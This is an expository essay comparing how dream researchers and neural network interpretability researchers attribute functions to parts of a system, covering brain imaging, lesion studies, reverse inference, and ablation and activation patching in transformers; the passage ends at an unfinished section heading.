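# Locating functions by activity, damage and disconnection: dream research and neural network interpretability

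## What it means to locate a function

In 2004 the Swiss neurologists Matthias Bischof and Claudio Bassetti described a 73-year-old woman who stopped dreaming after a stroke damaged a small area deep in the back of her brain. Her sleep was otherwise normal. Bower's *The woman who lost her capacity to dream* reported the researchers' view that the area might be a critical component of dreaming. Other outlets made stronger claims. BioSpace ran the headline *“Dream Center” Of The Brain Found*, and Mail & Guardian's *Sweet dreams are made of this …* (2004) said the scientists had found the region "where dreams originate".

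A localisation is a claim that a particular part of a system carries out a particular function. Researchers usually support one by recording which parts are active while the function runs, or by observing what stops after a part is damaged. Dream researchers have done both, and over the decades have attributed dreaming to the brainstem, to the parietal lobe, to the inner (medial) surface of the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, and to networks that span several regions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain an artificial neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. They now use the same two methods on language models, and they sometimes attribute a whole behaviour to one part of a network. When does either kind of evidence justify a localisation, and do interpretability researchers make the errors that dream researchers made?

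### Active, needed, or doing the work

The claim that dreaming "happens in" the occipital lobe may mean only that the lobe is active during dreams. It may also mean that dreaming stops without the lobe, or that the operations that make up a dream take place there and not in other tissue that relies on it. Headlines about the Swiss patient went from saying that dreaming needs the lobe to saying that the lobe produces dreams. Bassetti was more careful, telling Swissinfo's *Scientists chart the stuff dreams are made of* that the results offered a target for further study and that how the brain generates dreams was a completely open question.

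Activity evidence is a measured association between a part's activity and a function. It supports little beyond the claim that the part is active. Bernard (2020) describes a typical misuse, in which a researcher sees that region Z is active when a person feels fear and concludes that the person must be afraid whenever region Z is active. The observation doesn't support this reverse inference, because many other states might also activate region Z. Even a region that carries detailed information about a task may contribute nothing to it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work on human vision in which experimenters could identify the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the visual system. Only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Similarly, they note that language models can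 encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require.

Damage gives better evidence than activity that a task needs a particular brain region. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) draws the usual distinction well between regions that a task engages and regions it cannot do without, and argues that interpretability research lacks a comparable outside standard. But it also credits lesions (damage to brain tissue by injury, disease or surgery) with revealing which computations are necessary. That goes too far, because knowing which tissue a lesion removed is not enough to identify the computation that was lost with it.

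In *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain* (1874), the neurologist Hughlings Jackson wrote that locating the damage that destroys speech and locating speech "are two different things". He accepted that damage on one side of the brain, usually the left, could leave a person speechless, and he named the spot most often injured, but he refused to place speech there. His reasons had partly to do with what "speech" meant. A patient who could no longer say "gold is yellow" still understood the sentence when someone else said it, so Jackson concluded that some processes for words had survived, and he assigned them to the undamaged right hemisphere. Anyone who asked only where "language" was would have missed that these patients could still understand propositions but could no longer form them.

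Hu and colleagues make the same distinctions for neural networks in different terms. They separate information that is present in a part from information that later computation uses, and a part's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (what it does). In their account, a researcher who wants to establish a role has to name the operation that the part supposedly performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have effects, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. A single intervention that makes a behaviour fail seldom tests all of these predictions.

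### Necessary and sufficient

A part is necessary for a function if, under stated conditions, the function fails without it. A part is sufficient if it supports the function when experimenters remove the other parts being tested or hold them at uninformative values.

A part can be necessary for a function without performing it. Removing a radio's fuse stops the music, but the fuse only completes the circuit that powers the parts that select a station and turn the signal into sound. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, the psychologist Richard Gregory described a related mistake. Removing another part may make the radio howl, but it does not follow that the part's function was to suppress howling. Gregory argued that the removal leaves a different machine, in which each remaining part works in a changed environment. He thought brain imaging posed the same difficulty, because an observer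 who sees activity in one region must still relate it to everything else going on in the brain.

When experimenters temporarily silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, singing breaks down at once, but when they permanently destroy the region, the bird recovers its song. According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, silencing the region may disrupt singing indirectly by affecting a downstream area, and the bird sang again once that area had readjusted its activity. An experimenter who saw only the silencing result could easily conclude that the region produces song.

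Claims of sufficiency cause more trouble. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited …*, Grace Lindsay discusses the claim that a certain brainstem structure is necessary and sufficient for mouse cries. In formal logic, a sufficient condition guarantees the result by itself, but a mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords to cry. Experimenters mean that activating the structure produces cries when the rest of the animal is working normally. Since they rarely know the state of all the circuits between the structure and the throat, a slightly different experiment may give a different result. Lindsay concludes that sufficiency is always conditional, and that neuroscientists should study the conditions.

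Other neuroscientists had already proposed dropping the phrase "necessary and sufficient". Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*, defended it as a shorthand that geneticists had long used for the results of different kinds of experiment, without intending the logician's meaning. The shorthand does little harm if writers also state the experimental conditions. When they don't, "not necessary" is especially easy to misread. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that several studies had found unnecessary for retrieving a memory. Researchers relying on those studies alone might never have discovered that activating it can be enough to trigger retrieval. Such studies show that an animal can do without the area in a given task, under given conditions.

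Brain researchers once hoped to combine lesion studies, which would identify the regions necessary for a function, with imaging, which would identify the sufficient ones. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how that hope faded as researchers came to accept that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour, so some functions may have no region that is both necessary and sufficient. Activity in an intact brain also cannot show what a region would support alone, because the rest of the brain is working at the same time.

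### Measuring the brain

Most evidence about brain activity during sleep comes from three methods. One is positron emission tomography (PET), which detects radiation from a tracer injected into the bloodstream and maps blood flow or glucose use. Depending on the tracer, each image sums activity over a period of about a minute to tens of minutes.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag several seconds behind the activity of nerve cells. It can locate these changes to within a few millimetres.

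Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp millisecond by millisecond. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of very many cells, so the origin of a signal is hard to locate. PET and fMRI measure activity through its effects on blood supply or metabolism. None of the three methods intervenes on the part of the brain it measures.

### REM sleep, non-REM sleep and the dream report

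Sleep researchers identify sleep stages from EEG and recordings of eye movement and muscle tone. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard scheme. Non-REM sleep has three stages: a light onset stage in which brain waves slow and the eyes roll, a middle stage with short bursts of faster waves called spindles, and deep sleep, with large, slow delta waves. REM sleep combines low-amplitude, relatively fast brain activity with rapid eye movements and a loss of muscle tone.

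Early researchers equated REM sleep with dreaming because people they woke from it usually reported a dream, while people they woke from other stages rarely did. Later work weakened the link. Wong and colleagues give current figures of about 85 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep followed by a dream report, and 40 to 60 per cent of awakenings from non-REM sleep. The rates vary with the time of night and the definition of a dream. Wong and colleagues count any experience recalled from sleep, including a single static image or a stray thought. Non-REM reports tend to be less vivid and detailed, but reports from the onset of sleep can be as bizarre as those from REM, and late in the morning REM and non-REM reports may be indistinguishable. On this evidence, REM sleep is neither necessary nor sufficient for dreaming. A brain region that controls REM sleep could therefore be crucial to that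 sleep stage without being where dreams arise.

All these figures are based on dream reports, because nobody can observe a dream directly. *EEG oscillations during sleep and dream recall* concludes from this that the real object of study is dream recall. To report a dream, a person has to wake, remember it and put it into words, and may fail at any of these steps. Some people wake certain that they dreamed but cannot describe any of the dream. In *Structural differences between REM and non-REM dream reports assessed by graph analysis*, such "white dreams" followed about 16 per cent of awakenings from the middle stage of non-REM sleep and about 2 per cent of those from REM. Someone who reports nothing at all may not have dreamed, or may have forgotten the dream. Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, are a rare exception, because some of them can signal while asleep by moving their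 eyes in an agreed pattern.

The uncertainty also affects any attempt to localise dreaming. If a patient stops reporting dreams after damage to a region, they may have needed that region to dream, to remember dreams on waking, or to describe them. According to the Mail & Guardian, Bassetti tested his patient's attention, memory and waking imagination to avoid mistaking a poor memory for a lack of dreams. Good results make ordinary forgetting unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a specific problem with carrying memories from sleep into waking, because the patient takes the tests while awake.

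### The parts of a language model

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) introduced the description of transformers that most interpretability researchers now use. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer has two kinds of part, and both take the current stream as input, compute something from it and add the result back in.

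Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights, which sum to one, to the current position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of what it has extracted from those positions to the current stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the heads in each layer and works on one position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Golden Gate Bridge", where a head can bring information about "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP there can combine the two into a representation of the landmark.

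An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and contributes a fixed output vector multiplied by that number. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats single neurons and attention heads as the same kind of unit, each adding its own term to the stream.

Researchers also work with units that the model's designers never specified. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. These patterns are called learned features, and many are easier to interpret than neurons. But Hu and colleagues point out that such a decomposition is not unique, and that separately trained autoencoders may yield different individual features. Neurons,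 heads, layers and learned features all count as components when a researcher treats them as units.

For a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads in each layer, the final residual stream at a given position is

$$r_L = r_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\right)$$

where $r_0$ is the input embedding, $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The equation follows from the layer-by-layer version in *From Concepts to Components* (2025). Some newer designs depart from it: *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes models that learn which earlier outputs to take in at each point, where a standard transformer adds them all with equal weight.

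To predict the next token, the model rescales $r_L$, multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) explain in *Formulation* that, because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, researchers who hold the rescaling fixed can calculate how much each term in $r_L$ adds directly to a particular token's score. Neuroscientists have no such itemised account of a brain's output. Even for the model, the account is incomplete, because a component can also affect the score through other components. The stream is the only channel between layers, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), and what one component adds to it becomes part of the input to later components. The route by which one component's output reaches another is called an edge.

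Besides recording a component's activity, researchers can change it in two ways. In ablation, they replace the component's output with zero, an average or another uninformative value and see how the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they copy a component's activity from one run of the model into another, usually on a different input, and measure the effect on the output.

The sum makes ablation look simpler than it is. Setting $a_{\ell,h}$ to zero deletes one term from the equation, but the later terms do not stay as they were, since the model now computes them from an altered stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* stresses that these later changes follow no simple rule, mainly because of the MLPs and the rescaling steps between layers. If $r'_L$ is the final stream after the ablation, then

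$$r'_L - r_L = -a_{\ell,h} + \Delta_{\text{later}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{later}}$ is the total change in everything that the model computes after the head. An ablation experiment measures the effect of both terms together, and $\Delta_{\text{later}}$ may be the larger of the two.

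## What imaging of the sleeping brain shows about dreaming

### REM sleep and the brainstem

Modern sleep researchers first treated the pons, a part of the brainstem, as the source of dreams because they linked dreaming to REM sleep. Aserinsky and Kleitman, who described REM sleep in the early 1950s, suggested that dreams occur mainly during it. A larger study soon seemed to confirm this, with sleepers reporting dreams after 80 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep and only 7 per cent of those from non-REM sleep (Stucky, 2025, *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*). Physiologists also found that a network of cells in and around the pons starts REM sleep.

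In 1977 the Harvard psychiatrists Allan Hobson and Robert McCarley combined these findings in their activation-synthesis theory. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Cells in the pons switch REM sleep on and off.
2. During REM sleep the pons also sends out irregular bursts of signals, called PGO waves, which travel through the thalamus to the visual cortex.
3. People woken from REM sleep usually report a dream.
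4. The pons therefore starts dreams as well. Its bursts activate the forebrain, which makes the best story it can out of noisy input.

The awakenings show only that REM sleep and dream reports tend to go together. To conclude that the pons is the source of dreams, Hobson and McCarley had to assume that whatever starts REM sleep also starts dreaming. That would follow if REM sleep and dreaming were the same thing, or if dreams never occurred without REM sleep. Nobody had shown either, and much of the physiology came from animals, which cannot report dreams.

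Evidence against the assumption already existed. In the 1960s the psychologist David Foulkes stopped asking people "What were you dreaming?" and instead asked what had been going through their minds. He obtained dream reports from non-REM sleep. Some came from sleepers who had not yet had a REM period that night, so those reports could not be memories of REM dreams. Stucky cites an earlier review of 35 studies published between 1953 and 2000, in which recall from REM sleep stayed fairly stable while recall from non-REM sleep rose to about 60 per cent by the 1990s. Foulkes thought the early rates were so inconsistent partly because of the wording of the question and the exclusion of less visual experiences.

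Hobson replied that many non-REM dreams might come from REM processes too faint for the usual recordings to detect, and in 2000 he suggested that all sleep is more or less REM sleep. But if a dream report counts as evidence of hidden REM activity, no awakening can count against the claim that dreams need REM sleep.

The theory also made predictions about what people dream. Hobson and McCarley attributed dreams of flying to the activation of the brain's balance system during REM sleep, and the strangeness of dreams to chaotic signals from the pons. But Snyder and colleagues found only one flying dream in 635 reports collected from REM sleep in the 1960s, and rated most of the dreams as coherent, with little or nothing bizarre in them. Researchers who woke people during unusual bursts of eye movement found no matching peculiarities in their dreams.

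### What the PET studies compared

Three groups, led by Pierre Maquet, Allen Braun and Eric Nofzinger, published PET studies of REM sleep in 1996 and 1997. Maquet and Braun measured blood flow, and Nofzinger measured glucose use. *Dreaming as a story-telling instinct* (Pace-Schott, 2013) summarises these and later results. Activity falls across much of the brain when a person enters non-REM sleep. At the onset of REM sleep, the midline frontal areas and the deeper structures involved in emotion return to their waking level or exceed it. The outer parts of the frontal lobes, which contribute to planning and deliberate reasoning, stay about as quiet as in non-REM sleep. Areas further back, including parts of the parietal lobe, also stay about as quiet, which is puzzling because some people stop dreaming after damage there.

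Hobson had not predicted such a selective pattern, but he took it as support for his theory. Brain regions involved in emotion were active and those involved in planning were not, which seemed to explain why dreams are emotional and illogical.

All of these results come from comparing REM sleep with wakefulness or with non-REM sleep. Besides dreaming, these states differ in muscle tone, eye movements, the balance of chemical messengers in the brain, and how much the person responds to the outside world. Any of these could account for a difference in blood flow. The title of Maquet's paper, *Functional neuroanatomy of human rapid-eye-movement sleep and dreaming*, nevertheless suggests that a map of REM sleep is also a map of dreaming.

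PET was poorly suited to separating a dream from the sleep around it. Pereira, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sleep neuroimaging* that the glucose tracer gives researchers only one image a night. If a sleeper dreamed for half of the period the image covers, it would blend the dreaming half with the other half.

Researchers still compare sleep stages to explain dreams. Yang, Picchioni and colleagues (2025), in *Increased intra-thalamic and thalamo-cortical functional connections during human REM sleep*, began by asking how the immersive experiences of dreams arise without input from the senses. They recorded EEG and fMRI together from 12 people through whole nights. During REM sleep, but not during waking, every subnetwork of the thalamus was connected with several sensory networks at once. This finding might help to explain dreams, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of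 dreaming from that of the sleep stage.

### The default mode network

A second theory based on the PET results places dreaming in the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do than when they work on a task. The network includes areas along the midline of the frontal and parietal lobes and parts of the temporal lobes. People with nothing to do soon start to daydream, plan and remember, and later studies linked the network to this kind of mind wandering.

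The psychologist G. William Domhoff proposed in 2011 that dreaming might depend on a subsystem of this network. He rejected Hobson's view that dreaming is a kind of delirium, because systematic studies had found dream reports to be mostly coherent and concerned with everyday life. If dreams resemble ordinary undirected thought, it makes sense to look for their basis in the network that is active during such thought.

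Domhoff also co-authored the main attempt to test the idea, *Dreaming as mind wandering* (Fox, Nijeboer and colleagues, 2013). The paper first compares reports of dreams with reports of mind wandering. Both are mostly visual and auditory, usually emotional, and about current concerns. In two early laboratory studies, judges classed 24 and 19 per cent of the thoughts of relaxed, waking people as dreamlike. But dreams are stranger. A study of 12 people, one of the few to collect both from the same participants, found bizarre elements about twice as often in dreams as in waking fantasies.

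Fox and colleagues then pooled PET studies that had contrasted REM sleep with waking rest, and compared the result with an existing map of the default mode network. The two partly overlapped, in the medial prefrontal cortex, in memory structures of the temporal lobe and in the posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface towards the back of the brain. But many prefrontal regions involved in control were even quieter in REM sleep than in mind wandering, which they linked to the dreamer's failure to notice that the events are unreal. They concluded that dreaming is an intensified form of mind wandering.

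Fox and colleagues used REM sleep as a proxy for dreaming, which they acknowledged was problematic, and activity in the default mode network as a proxy for mind wandering. The overlap could also reflect something else that REM sleep and waking rest have in common, such as freedom from any external task. Reviewers also disagreed about where the overlap lay. Pace-Schott concluded from the PET studies in the same year that the posterior cingulate, one of the network's two central nodes, may not become as active in REM sleep as in waking.

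Studies of connectivity, which measure how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together, are also mixed. Pereira and colleagues report that the network stays connected as people fall asleep and loses connectivity as sleep deepens, which fits the decline in dream reports. But similar losses occur in patients with impaired consciousness, so they may reflect a general loss of awareness. In the only connectivity study of REM sleep that Pace-Schott could cite, one of the network's prefrontal subsystems was disconnected from the posterior cingulate. REM sleep yields the most dream reports, so this finding is easier to reconcile with Domhoff's proposal that dreaming depends on a subsystem than with a claim that it needs the whole network working together.

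### Dreams compared with dreamless sleep

In *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017), Siclari, Baird and colleagues compared periods of sleep that people said had contained a dream with periods of the same sleep stage that they said had not. They recorded EEG from 256 electrodes, whereas a sleep laboratory might otherwise use a few dozen at most, and used the pattern of signals across the scalp to estimate which parts of the cortex they came from. Throughout the night they woke each sleeper with a 1.5-second tone and asked what had been going through the sleeper's mind just before it. The sleeper could describe an experience, report a white dream (an experience whose content they could not recall), or report no experience.

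The first experiment used 233 awakenings of 32 people, and the second used 815 awakenings of seven people who had practised reporting dreams. Siclari and colleagues looked mainly at slow activity, between 1 and 4 cycles a second. Waves at this rate appear when large groups of nerve cells alternate between firing and silence, which interrupts communication between areas. In non-REM sleep, slow activity was weaker in the 20 seconds before a dream report than before a report of no experience. The difference was confined to a region at the back of the brain that covers much of the occipital lobe and extends up the inner surface of the parietal lobe to the posterior cingulate. Siclari and colleagues called this region the posterior "hot zone".

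They found nearly the same region in REM sleep, but with data from only ten people, because people seldom report dreamless REM sleep. Only six of the 69 people from whom they drew the first experiment's participants had given both kinds of report from REM sleep.

Faster activity, which often reflects more firing by nerve cells, varied with what people dreamed. Dreams with faces were associated with more of this activity near an area that responds to faces in waking life, and dreams with speech with more near Wernicke's area, which is involved in understanding language. These results are weaker because Siclari and colleagues did not correct the whole-brain comparisons for the number of places tested, and the follow-up tests on chosen regions only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

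In a third experiment, Siclari and colleagues tried to predict dreams in real time. A computer monitored slow and fast activity over the hot zone while seven new participants slept. It woke them from non-REM sleep when slow activity was low and fast activity high, which predicted a dream, or when the pattern was reversed, which predicted no experience. After they discarded recordings with artefacts, 33 of 36 predictions of a dream and 21 of 26 predictions of no experience were correct, an overall accuracy of 87 per cent.

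Comparing dreams with dreamless sleep within one stage removes most of the differences that confound a comparison of REM sleep with waking. In both conditions, the sleeper is in the same broad physiological state, has no task to perform, and is largely cut off from outside stimuli. The design also helps explain why PET and EEG seem to disagree about the posterior cingulate. The PET groups compared REM sleep with waking, while Siclari and colleagues compared dreams with dreamless sleep. A region can be less active in REM sleep than in waking and still be more active during a dream than during dreamless sleep.

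A sleep stage is still a coarse category. *Functional connectivity drifts during sleep as a marker of fluctuations* (2025) reports that a sizeable share of the recordings within any stage have connectivity more typical of another. Two recordings may both count as non-REM sleep even though one sleeper is much closer to waking than the other.

### How well the hot zone has held up

Some claims about the hot zone went well beyond correlation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where much of the team worked, announced that the result suggested dreaming "depends on" activity in the region. One co-author, Lampros Perogamvros, told The Scientist that it demonstrated that a restricted posterior region supports consciousness. The sleep researcher Robert Stickgold thought the data showed only that the zone was involved. He compared the stronger claim to explaining how people sign their names by pointing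 to the thumb and index finger.

Ruby (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, objected that the team had at best found correlates of dream recall, because the "dreamless" recordings may contain forgotten dreams. The white dreams in Siclari and colleagues' data partly address this objection. Slow activity in the hot zone was lower before white dreams than before reports of no experience, and did not differ detectably between white dreams and dreams with content. Forgetting a dream's content therefore cannot explain the result. But a person who reports a white dream still remembers having dreamed, so the comparison cannot rule out dreams that leave no memory at all.

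Ruby also listed 14 earlier studies with the same basic design, which had conflicting results and which Siclari and colleagues had not cited. Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020) ran a harder test in *The Dream Catcher experiment*. One team recorded sleepers in Finland and collected their dream reports. A second team received 54 one-minute recordings of non-REM sleep from nine people, half of them followed by a dream report, and had to sort the recordings without seeing the reports. After each attempt, the first team revealed a little more about how the recordings were grouped.

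| What the analysts knew | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the groupings | 54 | 29 (54%) |
| Which recordings formed a pair, one with a dream and one without | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Also which recordings came from the same person | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Also which of a person's recordings shared a report type | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| The two complete groups, without their labels | 1 | 0 |

None of these scores was significantly better than guessing. In the first round, the clustering method mostly grouped recordings by sleeper, because brain waves differed far more between people than between dreaming and dreamless sleep. The analysts based the final decision on measures from Siclari's published results and from another study, and all of these measures pointed to the wrong group.

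This failure to replicate is only weak evidence against the original finding. With nine participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. The analysts had 25 scalp EEG channels, so they could locate activity less precisely. The dreams were also minimal, consisting of single static scenes from the first hours of sleep.

The Dream Catcher team's explanation for their result is more damaging to the case for the hot zone. Slow activity is the standard measure of how deep non-REM sleep is, and people report fewer dreams from deeper sleep. The team had matched the dream and no-dream recordings for their mix of sleep stages, and the difference in slow activity disappeared. Perhaps Siclari's real-time system had woken people from light sleep when it predicted a dream and from deep sleep when it did not. Average slow activity over the hot zone was about ten times as high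 for predictions of no experience as for predictions of a dream, so the system was separating extremes, and a method that does this well can still fail on recordings selected to be alike. The explanation fits the REM result less well, because REM sleep is not graded by depth in this way, but that result comes from ten people.

The DREAM database, which Wong and colleagues released in 2025, pools 20 datasets with 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. Using six of the datasets, they trained classifiers to tell from the last 30 seconds of EEG before waking whether a person would report a dream or no experience. Each classifier's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen dream recording above a randomly chosen dreamless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best classifiers scored 0.59 for non-REM sleep and 0.70 for REM sleep. Both results beat a control with shuffled labels, so the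 EEG carries some information about dreaming, but the non-REM score is far lower than one might expect from the real-time test. The analysis used only three electrodes, one of them at the back of the head, so it is a poor test of the hot zone's location. It also included Siclari's own recordings, so it was not fully independent of that earlier work.

Another analysis of the same data favours the sleep-depth explanation. It used an automatic scoring program that estimates how closely each recording resembles each stage. The program rated non-REM recordings as more like waking when the sleeper then reported a dream.

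*Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* (Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues, 2024) supports the hot zone with a similar pattern in people with sleepwalking and related disorders. Slow activity at the back of the brain was lower before episodes that the patients remembered as an experience than before episodes they said were blank. However, Siclari led this study too, and the comparison included only 11 blank episodes.

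Most recent studies find less slow activity before non-REM dream reports, but they do not agree on where in the brain. According to the Dream Catcher team's survey of earlier non-REM studies, Siclari found the reduction in the parieto-occipital region, while three other groups found it in frontal and temporal or frontal and central regions. Stucky reviewed the field in 2025 and reported no consensus on the neural correlates of dreaming. He also found that dream recall is lower after an alarm than after someone calls the sleeper's name, so differences in how researchers wake people may explain part of the disagreement.

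### Reverse inference

Suppose that every group had found the hot zone. To conclude from an active hot zone that someone is dreaming would still be a reverse inference. The psychologist Russell Poldrack, who analysed such inferences in 2006, pointed out that their strength depends on how often the region is active when the mental process is absent. Let $D$ stand for a dream and $A$ for an active hot zone. By Bayes' rule,

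$$P(D\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(A\mid D)\,P(D)+P(A\mid \text{no }D)\,P(\text{no }D)}$$

The real-time test gives rough numbers if we count each wrong prediction as the opposite report. The zone was active in 33 of the 38 dreams, so $P(A\mid D)$ is about 0.87. It was also active in three of the 24 awakenings without a dream, so $P(A\mid \text{no }D)$ is about 0.13. Dreams made up 61 per cent of the awakenings. The formula gives 0.92, which is the proportion of dream predictions that were correct (33 of 36).

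In *Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states in sleep* (2026), people recalled a dream after 32 per cent of awakenings from deep sleep. If 0.32 is the starting probability and the other figures stay the same, the probability of a dream when the hot zone is active is 0.77.

The result changes much more if the person might be awake. Suppose someone sleeps eight hours a day, dreams for half of that time, and has an active hot zone throughout waking life. The last assumption is crude, but Siclari and colleagues note that many studies link areas within the zone to conscious perception in people who are awake. The zone would then be active for about 20 hours a day, and the person would be dreaming for only three and a half of those hours. At a random moment when the zone is active, the probability that the person is dreaming falls to about 0.17. An active hot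 zone is therefore good evidence of a dream only if the observer already knows that the person is asleep.

Hobson's reading of the PET scans has the same weakness. He inferred that dreams are emotional because areas involved in emotion were active, and that they are illogical because areas involved in planning were quiet, without estimating how often those areas are active or quiet for other reasons. Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they infer what a language model is doing from which of its components are active.

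Even a perfect reverse inference would not locate dreaming. If the hot zone were active in every dream and at no other time, an observer could detect dreams without error and still not know what the zone contributes to them. Its activity might reflect a general state, such as lighter sleep, that makes dreams more likely and also changes much else in the brain. The activity might also be a consequence of the dream. Cataldi and colleagues found that remembered content was associated with greater activation in the right medial temporal region, which is involved in memory and may have been storing an experience that arose elsewhere. Or the hot zone's activity might be a by-product of the process that drives the dream, with no effect on the dream itself. Siclari and colleagues concede that the zone may include areas that support unconscious aspects of dream generation, and that frontal areas may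 contribute to some dreams. Recordings alone cannot show whether the dream would have gone on without the region.

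## Brain injuries that stop dreaming

Researchers can study brain injuries to test whether dreaming requires a particular region. If people still dream after losing the region, dreaming does not require it. If they stop, the region may be necessary, but so may anything else the injury affected.

### Solms and the double dissociation

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms recalled in Times Higher Education that he began to doubt the brainstem theory when a patient told him he had stopped dreaming after a stroke that damaged only his forebrain. Solms then asked 361 neurological patients whether their dreaming had changed since their injury, and compared their answers with brain scans and psychological tests, according to Domhoff (2001) in *Why did empirical dream researchers reject Freud?* He also gathered cases other doctors had published since the 1880s. Dumont, Braun and Guimond, in *Dreaming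 and Unilateral Brain Lesions*, count 111 of these, including 45 people who had stopped dreaming completely.

Solms concluded that damage at either of two sites could stop dreaming. One was the junction of the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes, which supports spatial thinking and mental imagery, according to The Scientist's *Perchance to Dream*. The other was white matter in the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes, which surgeons cut in a psychiatric operation called frontal leucotomy.

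Solms used these patients to argue for a double dissociation between dreaming and REM sleep. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one function and spares another. This is weak evidence that the two functions depend on different parts, because the impaired one may be more fragile. In a double dissociation, damage to part A impairs function X and spares function Y, while damage to part B does the reverse. Greater fragility cannot explain both results, so X and Y probably depend on at least partly different tissue, but this does not show that A carries out X.

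Solms's claim has this form:

| Site of damage | Dreaming | REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Either forebrain site | Stops | Continues |
| Pons | Continues | Stops |

The first row has good support. In *Dreaming and REM sleep are controlled by different brain mechanisms* (2000), Solms wrote that the forebrain lesions had no appreciable effect on the frequency, duration or density of REM sleep. In *Parietal thalamocortical circuitry in global dream cessation* (2019), Hattingh studied three women who had stopped dreaming after strokes. All three still had REM sleep, and none reported a dream during their nights in the laboratory. One had gone more than four years without dreaming.

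But the first row alone does not refute Hobson. In his theory the pons starts the dream and the forebrain composes it, so someone with a healthy pons and a damaged forebrain could well have REM sleep without dreams. The two theories differ on the second row. If dreams start in the pons, a person who loses REM sleep because the pons is damaged should also stop dreaming.

Solms had much less evidence that dreaming can continue without REM sleep. Some of his patients still dreamed after damage to the pons, but such damage does not always abolish REM sleep. To fill the second row, researchers need people who can describe a dream even though their sleep recordings show no REM sleep. Such people are hard to find because a pons injury large enough to end REM sleep often leaves the person unconscious or unable to communicate.

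Other evidence partly fills this gap. Epileptic seizures can set off nightmares during non-REM sleep, and healthy people also report non-REM dreams. In 1978 Herman, Ellman and Roffwarg tested whether expectation could explain those reports. They led some sleepers, and some of the assistants who questioned them, to believe that a pill improved dream recall. Either group's belief could raise the number of non-REM dreams reported, but sleepers still reported many when neither they nor the assistants believed this. The claim that people can dream without REM sleep is therefore better supported than the double dissociation that Solms offered as evidence for it.

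### What Hobson and Domhoff disputed

Solms also proposed a new starting point for dreams, the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain, whose cells release dopamine. He argued that drugs that act on dopamine change dreaming without changing REM sleep, and that the frontal pathway probably carries dopamine. In his view, REM sleep was one of several triggers for a dream mechanism in the forebrain. As Domhoff (2005) points out, the new starting point was only a few centimetres from Hobson's. Solms inferred it mainly from the evidence about dopamine, because the lesions were in the forebrain and did not show where dreams started.

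Hobson conceded that the forebrain had more control over REM sleep than he had originally allowed. He still played down non-REM dreams, and he attributed the strangeness of dreams to the chemistry of REM sleep, when serotonin and noradrenaline are low and acetylcholine is high. Solms, who is also a psychoanalyst, had presented his results as a rescue of Freud's theory of dreams, and Hobson objected to this in his reply, *The ghost of Sigmund Freud haunts Mark Solms's dream theory*.

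Domhoff accepted that the lesion studies had revealed the outline of a neural network for dreaming, but he rejected the argument that this supported Freud. Even if dreams start in the forebrain, they might not mean anything. Researchers have to compare the content of dreams with people's waking lives to find out whether they do, and Solms had not done so.

Domhoff also used Solms's figures to argue against Freud's idea that dreams protect sleep. Of the patients who had stopped dreaming, 49 per cent reported disrupted sleep, compared with 32 per cent of those who still dreamed. Solms took the difference as support for Freud, but about half of the non-dreamers reported no disruption, which Domhoff thought was far too many for Freud's theory.

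The exact location of the lesions was also in doubt, though neither critic's argument depended on it. According to *Cessation of dreaming and ventromesial frontal-region infarcts* (2007), most of Solms's patients had tumours or diffuse injuries, which made the damage hard to locate precisely.

### A quiet region that dreams seemed to need

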